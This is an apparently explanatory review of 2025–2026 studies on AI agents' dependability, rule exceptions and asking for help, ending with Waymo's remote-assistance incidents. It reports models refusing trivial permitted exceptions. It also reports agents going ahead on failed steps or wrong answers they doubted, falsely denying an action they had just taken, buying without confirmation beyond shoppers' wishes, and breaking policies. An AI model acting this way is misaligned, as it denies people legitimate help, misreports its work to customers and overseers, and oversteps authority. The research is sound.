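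The agent with the higher average success is often, but not always, the more dependable one. In *OpenGameEval*, rankings by average success and by dependability nearly matched, with a correlation of 0.90. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which tests agents on software engineering, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 36. However, Astra earned full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with nine for Opus 5.5.

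Li and colleagues also found that, on average across 14 models, about 80% of failures mainly involved poor recovery from a tool error, a failed lookup or an unmet condition. The share was 96% for Claude Opus 5 and 97% for GPT-6 Astra. In some of these failures, the agent carried on as if the step had worked.

An agent would get a failed lookup if it searched for a merged supplier's new name, so this finding gives the thesis some support. However, an agent can also cause one by typing the wrong customer number. The researchers sorted failures by visible signs in the records, such as error messages, and say these signs don't establish the cause.

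### Changes during a task

Benchmarks that change the situation partway through a task come closer to testing how agents handle real exceptions. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has 227 tasks in which an event stops the agent's original plan from working, such as a price change while the agent is buying the cheapest flight. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded on 35.4% of tasks. Agents often kept acting on old information, misjudged what had changed or failed to check that their new plan had worked.

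*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents handle a change in the rules. An agent works through a series of cases from a field such as finance or cybersecurity and chooses one of four responses to each, from mild to strong. A hidden rule determines which response is best. The agent can investigate by testing cases of its own, and it receives scores for its decisions after each batch.

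Partway through the test, the rule changes without warning. One factor stops mattering, another replaces it, and the effect of a third reverses. It is as if the risk of fraud first depended on the size of an invoice and the supplier's country, and then the age of the supplier's bank account replaced the country and small invoices became riskier than large ones.

On a scale where random choices score 0% and perfect ones 100%, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Sol 61.9%. On the ordinary version of the task, without the surprise change, scores were 6.2 points higher on average. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained the most, 14.7 points, while GPT-6 Sol's score hardly moved. Most of GPT-6 Sol's errors therefore came from not fully learning the rule, rather than from the change.

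This is probably the best evidence in these tests that reasoning helps with unanticipated exceptions, but the agents had two advantages. They knew the four general types of rule, and the change never moved a rule from one type to another. More importantly, they could soon tell from falling scores that something was wrong. An agent that pays a merged supplier's old account may get no such signal for months.

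Training seems to reduce some of this weakness. *DynaWeave* (2026) describes a method for adding outside events to existing tasks, including some from a successor to tau-bench. It used the method to produce 2,095 scenarios and trained models of three sizes on successful attempts. All three did better on benchmarks with unexpected changes, including in settings outside their training, which is hard to explain if agents only learn a fixed response to each event. Events from the records of real companies would make a tougher test, since the method generates events from changes that seem relevant to each task. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) comes closer to this by basing its changes on how real tool servers have evolved.

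### Whether capability is enough

Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. A developer can investigate a fixed group of failures or keep the agent away from those tasks, but can't do either when the failures change from run to run. Rabanser and colleagues accept that perfect accuracy would make agents reliable without any separate effort, because an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, but they say current agents are far from that point.

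In *FinancialAuditBench*, two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor GPT-6 Astra, have the same average success rate (44%) but differ in consistency. Sol succeeds in all eight runs on 18% of tasks and Astra on 13%, although Astra succeeds at least once on more tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues also reply, less convincingly, that agents will stay far from perfect because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. A company's invoices don't become harder when researchers write a new test, so agents could become reliable enough for one job while still failing the hardest benchmarks.

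The accuracy an agent needs depends on how serious its mistakes are. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent working alone in a high-stakes setting must succeed between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time before it stops mattering how it fails, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that level. The company in the invoice example could break even with much lower accuracy when errors cost little.

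The essay concedes that extending the recent trend in a straight line would bring agents to perfect reliability in about three years. It rejects that forecast on the assumption that each tenfold cut in unreliability will be about as hard as the one before. If an agent took two years to go from 90% to 99% reliability, it would need roughly two more to reach 99.9%. Even on that assumption, unreliability would delay autonomous agents in many jobs by several years rather than rule them out permanently.

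## Whether AI agents bend rules and ask for help when they should

Unlike the disturbances in the Princeton tests, a real exception often changes the right answer, so an agent must decide whether to depart from a rule and whether to ask someone. Suppose a company's rule is to pay an invoice only if the supplier's name matches the purchase order. If the merged supplier's invoice arrives under a different name, an agent that follows the rule will leave a genuine bill unpaid, but one that ignores it might one day pay a fraudster. The agent could instead ask someone, which would take a few minutes of that person's time.

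### A torn shirt and a bag of flour

DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues gave ten short scenarios to 303 Americans and to 13 AI models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Each scenario states a policy and describes a case that breaks it, at one of six levels of severity. In one, a friend who needs flour for a birthday cake has set a $10 limit, and the cheapest flour in the shop costs between $10.01 and $25. In another, a company takes back shirts only in their original condition, and a customer wants to return one that arrived torn. Each person answered every scenario once, at a random level of severity, so about 50 people judged each of the 60 combinations of scenario and severity.

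People were usually willing to make an exception when the breach was tiny or the rule didn't seem to serve its purpose. When the flour cost one cent too much, 92.3% bought it, and 72.7% accepted the torn shirt. They became stricter as the breach grew: 59.6% would deliver a pizza to a customer 0.01 miles outside the delivery area, but only 9.4% would deliver one 15 miles outside it.

The models mostly refused, however small the breach. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 combinations, and Anthropic's refused more often in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48.

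The shirt is a better example of an exception than the flour. The returns policy is presumably meant to stop customers from returning shirts they damaged themselves, so applying it is wrong when the company caused the damage. The flour, at $10.01, is only a cent over the limit, and the friend may well have considered prices slightly above $10 when setting it.

### Prompts, reasoning and fine-tuning

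DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues tried three remedies. They first told models to decide within an ethical framework, such as consequentialism, which judges an action by its results. This barely helped, because the models still justified refusing under whichever framework they were given. When told to use consequentialism, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused on the grounds that an extra cent could upset the friend.

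They also had models reason step by step before answering, and further trained (fine-tuned) models on a small set of examples. Some examples contained only people's yes-or-no answers, while others also included their explanations, such as that the customer shouldn't pay for damage they didn't cause. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between a model's refusal rate and people's.

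| Remedy | Model | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | GPT-4o mini | 45.3 | 40.6 |
| Fine-tuning on yes-or-no answers | GPT-4o | 42.6 | 29.3 |
| Fine-tuning on yes-or-no answers | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4 | 16.2 |
| Fine-tuning on explanations | GPT-4o | 42.6 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuning on explanations | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4 | 21.9 |
| Fine-tuning on explanations, then testing on other scenarios | GPT-4o | 42.6 | 23.6 |
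| Fine-tuning on explanations, then testing on other scenarios | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4 | 15.8 |

Fine-tuning worked far better than the other remedies, and it also helped in scenarios the models had not trained on. A model trained only on people's answers about flour, for instance, also became more flexible about shirts and loans. Explanations seemed to help GPT-4o a great deal, since it learned more from 50 of them than from 303 answers alone. But Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better with answers alone, so it isn't clear that models generally need to see people's reasons. The GPT-4o figures are also less complete, because OpenAI's platform rejected the training data for at least half of the scenarios.

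The gaps are hard to interpret. If people's refusal rates ranged evenly from 0% to 100%, a model that answered at random would have an average gap of 25 points, about the same as GPT-4o's on new scenarios. To check whether fine-tuning had simply made the models more lenient, the researchers shuffled the severity levels. The models matched people best when the levels were in the right order, so the models must have learned something about which breaches are worse.

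A model that always gave the majority's answer would also have an average gap of 25 points. A model does best on this measure when its answers to the same question vary as much as people's do, but a shirt company would probably prefer an agent that accepts every torn shirt to one that accepts 73% of them.

### A cheaper remedy

Fine-tuning takes data and money that many companies don't have. Khan (2025), in *From Literal to Liberal*, tried to get a similar effect with a prompt alone. The prompt tells the model to work through four steps:

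1. Separate the user's underlying goal from the explicit rule.
2. Decide whether the rule is a hard constraint, such as a safety or legal requirement, or a soft guideline, such as a budget.
3. Compare the harm from following the rule with the harm from breaking it.
4. Make a decision and justify it.

In one of Khan's scenarios, an employee needs a laptop that costs $1,501.50, but the budget is $1,500. GPT-4o refused to buy it when asked directly and when told to think step by step. With Khan's prompt, it classified the budget as a soft guideline and bought the laptop.

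GPT-4o gave the answer Khan considered right in 19 of 20 scenarios (95%) with his prompt, 16 (80%) with a plain question and 15 (75%) with step-by-step reasoning. A difference of three or four scenarios could easily be chance. Khan tested no other model and decided the right answers himself. In the one scenario the model got wrong with his prompt, a user wanted a home assistant to turn off a smoke detector for 15 minutes during maintenance. Khan had set "yes" as the right answer, but the model refused on safety grounds. Khan then argued that the refusal was better behaviour than the answer he had chosen.

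GPT-4o refused nearly every exception in the larger study, but it scored 80% on Khan's scenarios when asked a plain question, making most of the exceptions Khan wanted. How rigid a model looks therefore depends heavily on the choice of scenarios. None of Khan's four steps includes deciding whether to check with the person who set the rule.

### Whether strictness is a mistake

DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues treat people's answers as the standard, but the majority may be wrong. In one scenario, 83.3% of participants said they would drive through a red light to help someone who had fainted on the pavement. In another, 79.1% said they would immediately give food stamps to a family whose income was one dollar above the legal limit. A welfare officer who did that might be breaking the law, and the participants were not welfare officers. The researchers accept that professionals may follow policy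 more closely, and that a company may want strictness where an exception could have legal consequences or affect many other people.

An agent's leniency also has wider effects than a clerk's. A clerk who overlooks a one-cent breach of a $10 limit doesn't change the limit for everyone else, but if every copy of an agent overlooks it, the limit has in effect become $10.01, and the same argument then applies to the next cent. Customers can also learn which stories work. A claim that a shirt arrived torn is easy to make and hard to check, so the best policy for a company with a million customers may be stricter than most people's answer to a single case.

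The format of the questions may matter even more. The sensible response to the flour problem is to call the friend, but the study allowed only yes or no. GPT-4o ended its answer about the extra cent by proposing to tell the friend about the price. The researchers counted this as a refusal, although telling the friend would probably have taken one text message. A yes-or-no test therefore can't distinguish an agent that rigidly refuses from one that would stop and ask.

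The scenarios also state one rule at a time, which may make models look stricter than they would be at work. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) tested AI models that check whether behaviour breaks a rule. The models found fewer violations of a rule when it was part of a full set of rules than when it appeared alone. Many of the largest changes involved style rules, such as being concise, so the effect on a refund policy could be smaller.

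Two studies suggest that models don't always apply rules to the letter. *SafePyramid* (2026) gave models policies with written exceptions and found that they can make too many exceptions. A common error was to apply an exception because one phrase in the case resembled it, while missing context that ruled it out. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) found that models' answers to hard questions about what is legally reasonable matched people's fairly well, though the models' answers varied less.

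An agent's answer to a hypothetical question may also be a poor guide to what it does. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), agents handled simulated bank customers under a manual of conduct rules and broke a rule in 287 conversations. In about a quarter of these, the agent told the customer that it couldn't do what it had just done. Typically, a customer wanted to withdraw from a credit agreement after the deadline. The agent processed the withdrawal, and when the customer then asked for an exception, it replied that the deadline had passed. The customer's second message followed a script that assumed a refusal, which may have prompted the false denial. Even so, a test based only on what such an agent says would overestimate how strictly it follows the rules.

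### Newer models

The newest models in the exceptions study date from 2025, and nobody seems to have published a direct rerun with 2026 models. Two related studies suggest that some of the rigidity has lasted.

*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested 18 versions of models such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each of 1,290 invented cases, a user asks for help getting round a rule. Some of the rules are fair, and the models should refuse to help evade them. Others are unjust or absurd, come from someone with no authority, or are reasonable but the user has a compelling reason to break them.

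The models refused or avoided helping in 75.4% of the cases where Pattison and colleagues thought they should help. They helped in only 22.7% of cases where the rule was sound but an exception was justified. Concern about dangerous information explains part of this, but the models still failed to help in 59.6% of the cases that involved no such information. They did distinguish between requests to some extent, helping with only 4.2% of requests to evade fair rules.

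More than half of the refusals included a discussion of why the rule might not deserve obedience. Human reviewers found that the AI model classifying the responses overcounted these discussions, so the true share is probably lower. But many models evidently recognised a reason for an exception and still refused.

This test differs from the flour test because the user wants help evading someone else's rule and may be lying about the circumstances, whereas a company's own agent has authority to apply the company's policy. A model could reasonably be more cautious with a stranger. A model that helps more often also doesn't necessarily have better judgement. Grok 4 helped in 58% of the deserving cases, compared with roughly 10% for GPT-5.4, but it also helped a third of the users who wanted to evade fair rules.

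A shopping experiment comes closer to the flour scenario. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) asked 16 models to buy clothes or book hotels for someone. The models could buy, ask for confirmation or decline. When an otherwise suitable item cost 20% more than the shopper's stated limit, the models bought it 0.4% of the time. When the price was below the limit and the instructions left them fairly free to buy, they bought more than 90% of the time, and how close the price was to the limit made little difference.

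That looks like a strict reading of the limit, but a person might also refuse to pay $12 when told to spend no more than $10. Shimizu and colleagues didn't test a price one cent over the limit, so their result is consistent with rigidity but isn't strong evidence of it.

The same models were much less careful about limits that nobody had stated. Fifteen people played the shopper and marked how far they would let an agent go in each case without checking with them. When they would not have allowed an automatic purchase, the models bought anyway 39% to 87% of the time, depending on the model. People chose "confirm first" in about half of all cases, but the models asked in only 4%.

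This is partly because the instructions told the models that the shopper did not want unnecessary interruptions. When the instructions were to buy only if certain and otherwise ask, every model almost always held back from buying items with missing or conflicting information. The people also disagreed a good deal about when a model should ask before buying, but most wanted more say than the models gave them, even when the item was a good match, returnable and well within budget.

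### Finding out what the instructions left out

Before an agent can ask for help, it must notice that it doesn't know something. *HiL-Bench* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 150 programming tasks and 150 database tasks. In each task, experts removed or muddled three to five pieces of essential information, called blockers. One task is to count the "quick" pit stops in a racing database, with no definition of quick. Another refers to schools in northern California but names schools in southern California. The agent can't find the intended answer by searching, and there are too many possibilities for it to guess.

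Agents discover most blockers only as they work. For example, an agent may have to open the database to discover that any of seven columns could be the "overall" rating. Trinh and colleagues confirmed this by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the written instructions for the database tasks but no access to the databases. It asked about only 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it could explore the databases.

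The agent can ask a simulated colleague, played by an AI model, questions. If a question is about one of the blockers, the colleague gives the missing information. Otherwise, it replies only that the question is irrelevant.

A score called Ask-F1 measures how well an agent asks. It combines recall, the share of blockers that the agent asks about, with precision, the share of its questions that are relevant:

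Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either one is low. Suppose a task has five blockers. An agent that asks 50 questions and uncovers four blockers has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, which gives an Ask-F1 of 14.5%. An agent that asks a single relevant question has perfect precision but a recall of 20%, and scores 33%. To score well, an agent has to find most of the blockers while asking few irrelevant questions.

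When given all the information, the four models in the main experiment solved between 86% and 91% of the database tasks and between 67% and 85% of the programming tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to ask for what was missing, the best result was 39% on the database tasks and 9% on the programming tasks. The table combines the database and programming results and includes two models added later.

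| Model | Tasks solved at least once in three attempts | Blockers found | Relevant questions | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 4% | 18% | 56% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9% | 25% | 53% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 48% | 39% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 49% | 40% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27% | 50% | 36% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29% | 53% | 53% | 53% |

The share of tasks solved understates how well the agents ask for help, because an agent must find every blocker to solve a task. A typical task has 3.8 blockers. If GPT-5.5 found each one independently with a probability of 53%, it would find all of them about 9% of the time in one attempt and about 25% of the time in at least one of three attempts, which is close to its actual result. By the same calculation, an agent would have to find about 97% of blockers to find all of them in 90% of tasks.

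Trinh and colleagues also chose only tasks that agents almost never solved without asking, so their results show how agents behave when they need to ask, but not how often they need to in ordinary work.

### Different ways of not asking

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex rarely noticed that anything was missing. They asked fewer than two questions per task and mostly went ahead on wrong assumptions. In one database task, GPT-5.4 read in the documentation that a column measuring economic resilience did not exist, but wrote a query that used it anyway. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked an average of 6.6 questions on database tasks, many of them too broad to get an answer.

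Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes noticed a problem and failed to act on it. In each of the 20 database failures examined, it had pursued the wrong goal or invented information while it was free to ask for help. In eight of them, it submitted an answer despite having clear evidence that the answer was wrong. Earlier tests found that models' confidence ratings separate successes from failures only moderately well. The sample of 20 is small, but it suggests that even when an agent correctly doubts its answer, it may not act on that doubt.

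Models can seemingly be trained to ask for help. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small model, with a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. A final bonus depended on the share of blockers it found. After training on 120 tasks of one kind, the model found more blockers, asked more precise questions and solved more of the 30 tasks held back for testing. Training on database tasks also improved its results on programming tasks, and vice versa, though by less.

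With these rewards, a question is worth asking whenever it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant, even without the bonus. A company's threshold should depend on its own costs. In the invoice example, a question costs $20 and an unnoticed error costs $500, so an agent should ask whenever the chance of preventing an error is above 4%.

Qwen may have partly learned what kind of question the simulated colleague would accept. A real colleague might answer a vague question helpfully or give a wrong answer to a precise one. But Qwen also improved on a different kind of task, which is hard to explain if it had learned only facts about databases. The jump from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 also suggests that language models can get better at asking.

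### Missing goals and missing rules

Some gaps in a task's instructions stop an agent from finishing, while others let it finish and do harm. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects by rewriting each of 48 tasks in six ways, making the goal, the background information or the rules either ambiguous or missing. It tested five models in four scaffolds, for 20,160 runs in all. The table gives the average results.

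| Problem with the instructions | Finished the task | Obeyed the rules | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous background | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing background | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous rules | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing rules | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

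When the rules were missing, agents finished as many tasks as they did with full instructions, but every run that finished the task broke at least one rule. A manager who checked only whether the work was done would miss these violations, but would see the failures that missing goals cause.

Nobody told the agents the rules they broke, so the 0% figure is better read as a measure of risk than of poor judgement. Still, some of the forbidden actions should have raised doubts. In one task, an agent could break the rules by using a prohibited source of login credentials, and a careful employee might have checked first.

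Nobody replied to the agents' questions in this experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. They replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with the same agent's result on the fully specified task. This raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the rules were missing. The 3.2% figure implies that agents asked a question in only about 4% of the runs with missing rules.

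One would expect this if agents ask for help mainly when they are stuck. An agent without a goal may have no obvious next step, but it can continue without a missing rule, just as it can still pay the merged supplier's old account.

How often agents asked questions also depended on the scaffold. Agents running in NullClaw asked in 26.6% of the runs with incomplete instructions, compared with about 9% to 11% in the other three scaffolds. Trinh and colleagues describe agents' failure to ask well as a flaw in the models, but they used only one basic scaffold. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that a company could make the same model ask more questions by changing the software around it, though the questions wouldn't necessarily be better.

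### When an answer comes too late

Asking a question helps less once the agent has built on a wrong guess. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* by removing information from tasks and supplying it later, at points from 10% to 90% of the number of steps an agent normally takes with full instructions. The agents couldn't ask for anything, so the results show how much an answer helps, separately from how well the agent asks.

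The clearest results came from MCP-Atlas, a set of short tasks that require software tools. The table gives the share of cases in which an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts.

| When the agent got the missing information | Missing goal | Missing input, such as which data to use |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
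| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An explanation of the goal lost most of its value soon after the agent was 10% of the way through a task, which means after the first step or two, since these tasks usually take 6 to 20 steps. Information about inputs helped less at first but kept a little of its value until about halfway. This makes sense because nearly everything an agent does depends on the goal, while only some steps depend on a particular file.

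The data from Gulati and colleagues don't support their further, general claim that an answer after the midpoint is worse than no answer. The drop from 33% to 25% for late information about inputs amounts to about two cases out of 28. On programming tasks, agents that received an explanation of the goal at the 90% mark still succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% without one. A late answer may sometimes confuse an agent, but these samples are too small to show this.

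The researchers then let three models from late 2025 ask questions at any point, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, at about the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Although GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude, it succeeded in only 3% of sessions, compared with Claude's 11%.

Agents can't always ask everything at the start. Claude Opus 4.6 could find only 11% of the blockers in Trinh and colleagues' database tasks before it began exploring. An agent can confirm the goal before it does anything else, but it can't ask about a strange column in a database it hasn't opened. Low-effort exploration before any serious commitment would ease the conflict between the two findings.

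For many exceptions, whether the next step can be reversed matters more than how much of the work is already done. An invoice agent can safely discover a name mismatch at the last moment, as long as it asks before sending the money.

### Whether the two failures share a cause

Agents seem to follow written limits too strictly and to guess too freely where nothing is written. The shopping experiment shows both tendencies in the same models, which almost never exceeded a stated price limit but often overstepped limits that shoppers had not stated. The way companies train and test agents may explain this. Trinh and colleagues point out that the usual benchmarks supply complete instructions and score only the result, so a lucky guess scores as well as a good question. If training works the same way, an agent would learn that it is rewarded for obeying every written rule, sometimes for filling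 gaps with guesses, and never for asking.

That explanation is plausible but still a conjecture, because none of these studies examined how companies trained the models. It also predicts more obedience to written rules than agents show. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), agents violated policy in 95.3% of risky cases when their instructions did not include the policy. Including it reduced the rate to 40.7%, so agents still often broke a rule they could read. With the policy included, the rate ranged from 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% for GPT-5.4 nano, one of OpenAI's smallest models.

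Rigidity could also have a separate cause. Pattison and colleagues attribute it to safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests and may make them suspicious of any rule-breaking. This would explain why a model won't help a tenant get around an absurd rule, but not why a programming agent invents a database column instead of asking.

The strongest link between the two failures is that models often seem to recognise a problem without changing what they do. In many of the refusals in *Blind Refusal*, the model acknowledged a reason to make an exception. In the shopping experiment, models had flagged the problem in 60% of the cases where they bought an item despite missing or conflicting information. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes submitted database answers it had good reason to think were wrong. This shared pattern doesn't prove that the failures have the same cause, but it suggests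 that better reasoning about exceptions won't be enough unless it also affects what agents do.

GPT-5.4 did worse than Claude and Gemini models in two studies, which is another hint that one weakness causes both failures. Pattison and colleagues found that Claude and Gemini models were the best at judging whether a rule deserved obedience, while GPT-5.4 helped in few deserving cases. In Trinh and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found about twice as many blockers as GPT-5.4. But three model families are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in many other ways.

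Researchers could test the idea more directly by fine-tuning a model on people's explanations of when to bend a rule and then checking whether it asks better questions on *HiL-Bench*. They could also train a model to ask for help and then give it the flour problem. Both kinds of training carried over to new tasks of the same sort, but none of these studies tested whether either kind improves the other judgement. Training on the explanations might even make a model worse at asking for help. The people who explained why they would buy the flour had no option to ring their friend, so a model that learns from them may learn to trust its own guess about what someone wants.

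## Exceptions in deployed robotaxis and workplace AI

Researchers chose the exceptions in the tests so far, but deployed systems have to deal with whatever comes up, and their owners pay for the people who help. Robotaxis are a useful case because nobody sits behind the wheel, yet the car can contact a person elsewhere. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, provides more than half a million robotaxi rides a week in American cities (Nusca, 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*).

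### What Waymo's remote assistants do

Waymo's software does all the driving, but when it encounters something ambiguous, it sends a question to a pool of remote assistants and stays in control of the car while it waits. An assistant answers, usually within seconds, and then takes the next question from another car. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo said the simplest questions are about whether a car is empty or clean, while harder ones are about how to get around an obstacle. The software can reject the path an assistant suggests, for example if a cyclist is about to cross it.

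Assistants can help only if the software detects something unusual, because they don't watch the cars for trouble. Similarly, a clerk can help with a merged supplier only if the invoice agent flags the invoice.

Waymo's remote assistants do not steer its cars. A specially trained assistant can use a tool to move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but by February 2026 nobody had used it outside training. Waymo also has a more senior team, based entirely in the United States, that deals with collisions, the police and towing. Tesla told the senator that its operators can take direct control as a last resort, at up to 10 mph.

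Waymo's cars request help even when they could confidently proceed without it, and the company says the software resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. Waymo argues that the number of requests therefore reveals little about how well its cars drive. That is fair, but Senator Edward J. Markey had also asked how often a person's input changed what the car did, which would be much more informative. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by his staff, states that all seven companies they questioned refused to say how often people intervene.

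### How many people per car

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one assistant for every 43 cars, though some of the fleet is always parked or charging.

The same figures imply an upper limit on how much help each ride gets. Seventy assistants on duty at all times provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo's cars were then completing about 400,000 rides a week, so there was at most 1.8 minutes of an assistant's time per ride. If each answer took 30 seconds and the assistants were never idle, they could answer about three and a half questions per ride. The true number must be lower, because assistants need spare time to answer quickly, but it could be anywhere from one question per ride to one per hundred rides.

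Even the upper limit implies a large saving in drivers. If the cars average 15 mph, four million miles takes about 267,000 hours of driving, or 23 hours for every hour that an assistant is on duty. But assistants are only a small part of the staff. Waymo also pays for mechanics, cleaners, security guards and people who retrieve cars, and it hasn't published enough to show whether the service makes money.

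It is also unclear how quickly the need for help is falling. Waymo told the senator that software improvements had "materially reduced" requests per mile, but gave no figures. Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology* reports that the company had kept its staffing confidential until that week, so there is no earlier ratio of cars to assistants for comparison. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) reports that the fleet had grown to between 4,000 and 4,500 cars by October. If Waymo still had 70 assistants on duty then, each would cover about 60 cars, but it may have hired more.

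### A wrong answer about a school bus

Remote assistants can also make mistakes. Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading children, and Austin's school district reported that several Waymo cars didn't stop. In December 2025, Waymo told the federal safety regulator that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software.

A month later, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody aboard approached a school bus in Austin with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigator, describes what followed. The car was the first vehicle to stop, and it sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles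 also passed the bus, and nobody was hit.

Until it acted on the answer, the software did what the designers of an escalation system would want. It detected an unusual situation, stopped and asked a precise question. The car would have obeyed the law if it had stayed where it was.

Every company told the senator that its software would ignore dangerous advice. This protection works best when the software can check the advice itself, for example by detecting a cyclist about to cross the suggested path. It is much weaker when the software requests help because it can't interpret the scene, since it then has little basis for rejecting the reply. The senator's staff wondered whether the assistant had a US driving licence. The lack of one seems unlikely to be the explanation, because the assistants Waymo allows to work on a foreign licence are in the Philippines.

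### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation contributed to a power cut across nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars were already programmed to treat junctions with dark signals as four-way stops. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Sometimes, however, a car sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it could go, and waited for the reply. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in the early days of its service.

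For several hours, the system coped. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) gave this timeline:

- At about noon, its cars began detecting dark signals.
- At about 3 p.m., it started calling cars back because some of its own facilities had lost power.
- At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, and assistants took longer to answer. Some cars stood waiting at junctions and added to the congestion.
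- At about 5:55 p.m., it suspended the service and hurried to park its cars or bring them back.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. In more than 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. (Its account of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis seems to confuse stops with cars.)

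The number of stops exaggerates the trouble with dark signals because it includes stops in ordinary traffic jams, and Waymo gave no figure for a normal day. For a rough comparison, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, and six on the previous Saturday. It warns that staff were too busy to record everything and that the cars' effects are hard to distinguish from those of the power cut.

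A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the calls, mostly on hold. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, so stopping new rides did not quickly clear the streets.

### When exceptions arrive together

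A dark traffic light is an anticipated exception, and Waymo's cars could usually handle one without help. The company was much less prepared for hundreds of cars sending requests about dark lights at the same time. Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, considered this a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software.

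Suppose each of 70 assistants can answer one question a minute, and each of 3,000 cars has a 1% chance of asking one in any given minute, independently of the others. The assistants would receive about 30 questions a minute and hardly ever more than 50, so they could easily keep up.

Suppose that a power cut makes each of 829 cars send a question after every five minutes of driving. If the cars never had to wait, they would send about 166 questions a minute. The assistants can answer only 70 a minute, so the queue grows until about 350 cars are moving and 480 are waiting. Each car then waits nearly seven minutes for an answer, even if the assistants serve no other city. To prevent the queue, the company would need at least 166 assistants, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day.

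The costs in the earlier invoice example are based on exceptions arriving at a fairly steady rate. If a new tax law made half of a company's invoices unusual in the same week, a standby team large enough for an average week would be far too small. Copies of the same agent are especially likely to need help at the same time because they share weaknesses.

According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law-school research centre, some robotaxis were also blocking others, so someone might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if assistants treat each car as a separate case.

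Waymo responded mainly by reducing the number of questions from its cars. It can now mark an area as blacked out, so cars there need fewer confirmations to cross dark junctions. An alert also warns staff when questions about dark signals spike. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said that it had increased training for its hotline staff and begun to prioritise urgent problems. It would not tell the city how many assistants it has per car or when its response times would improve.

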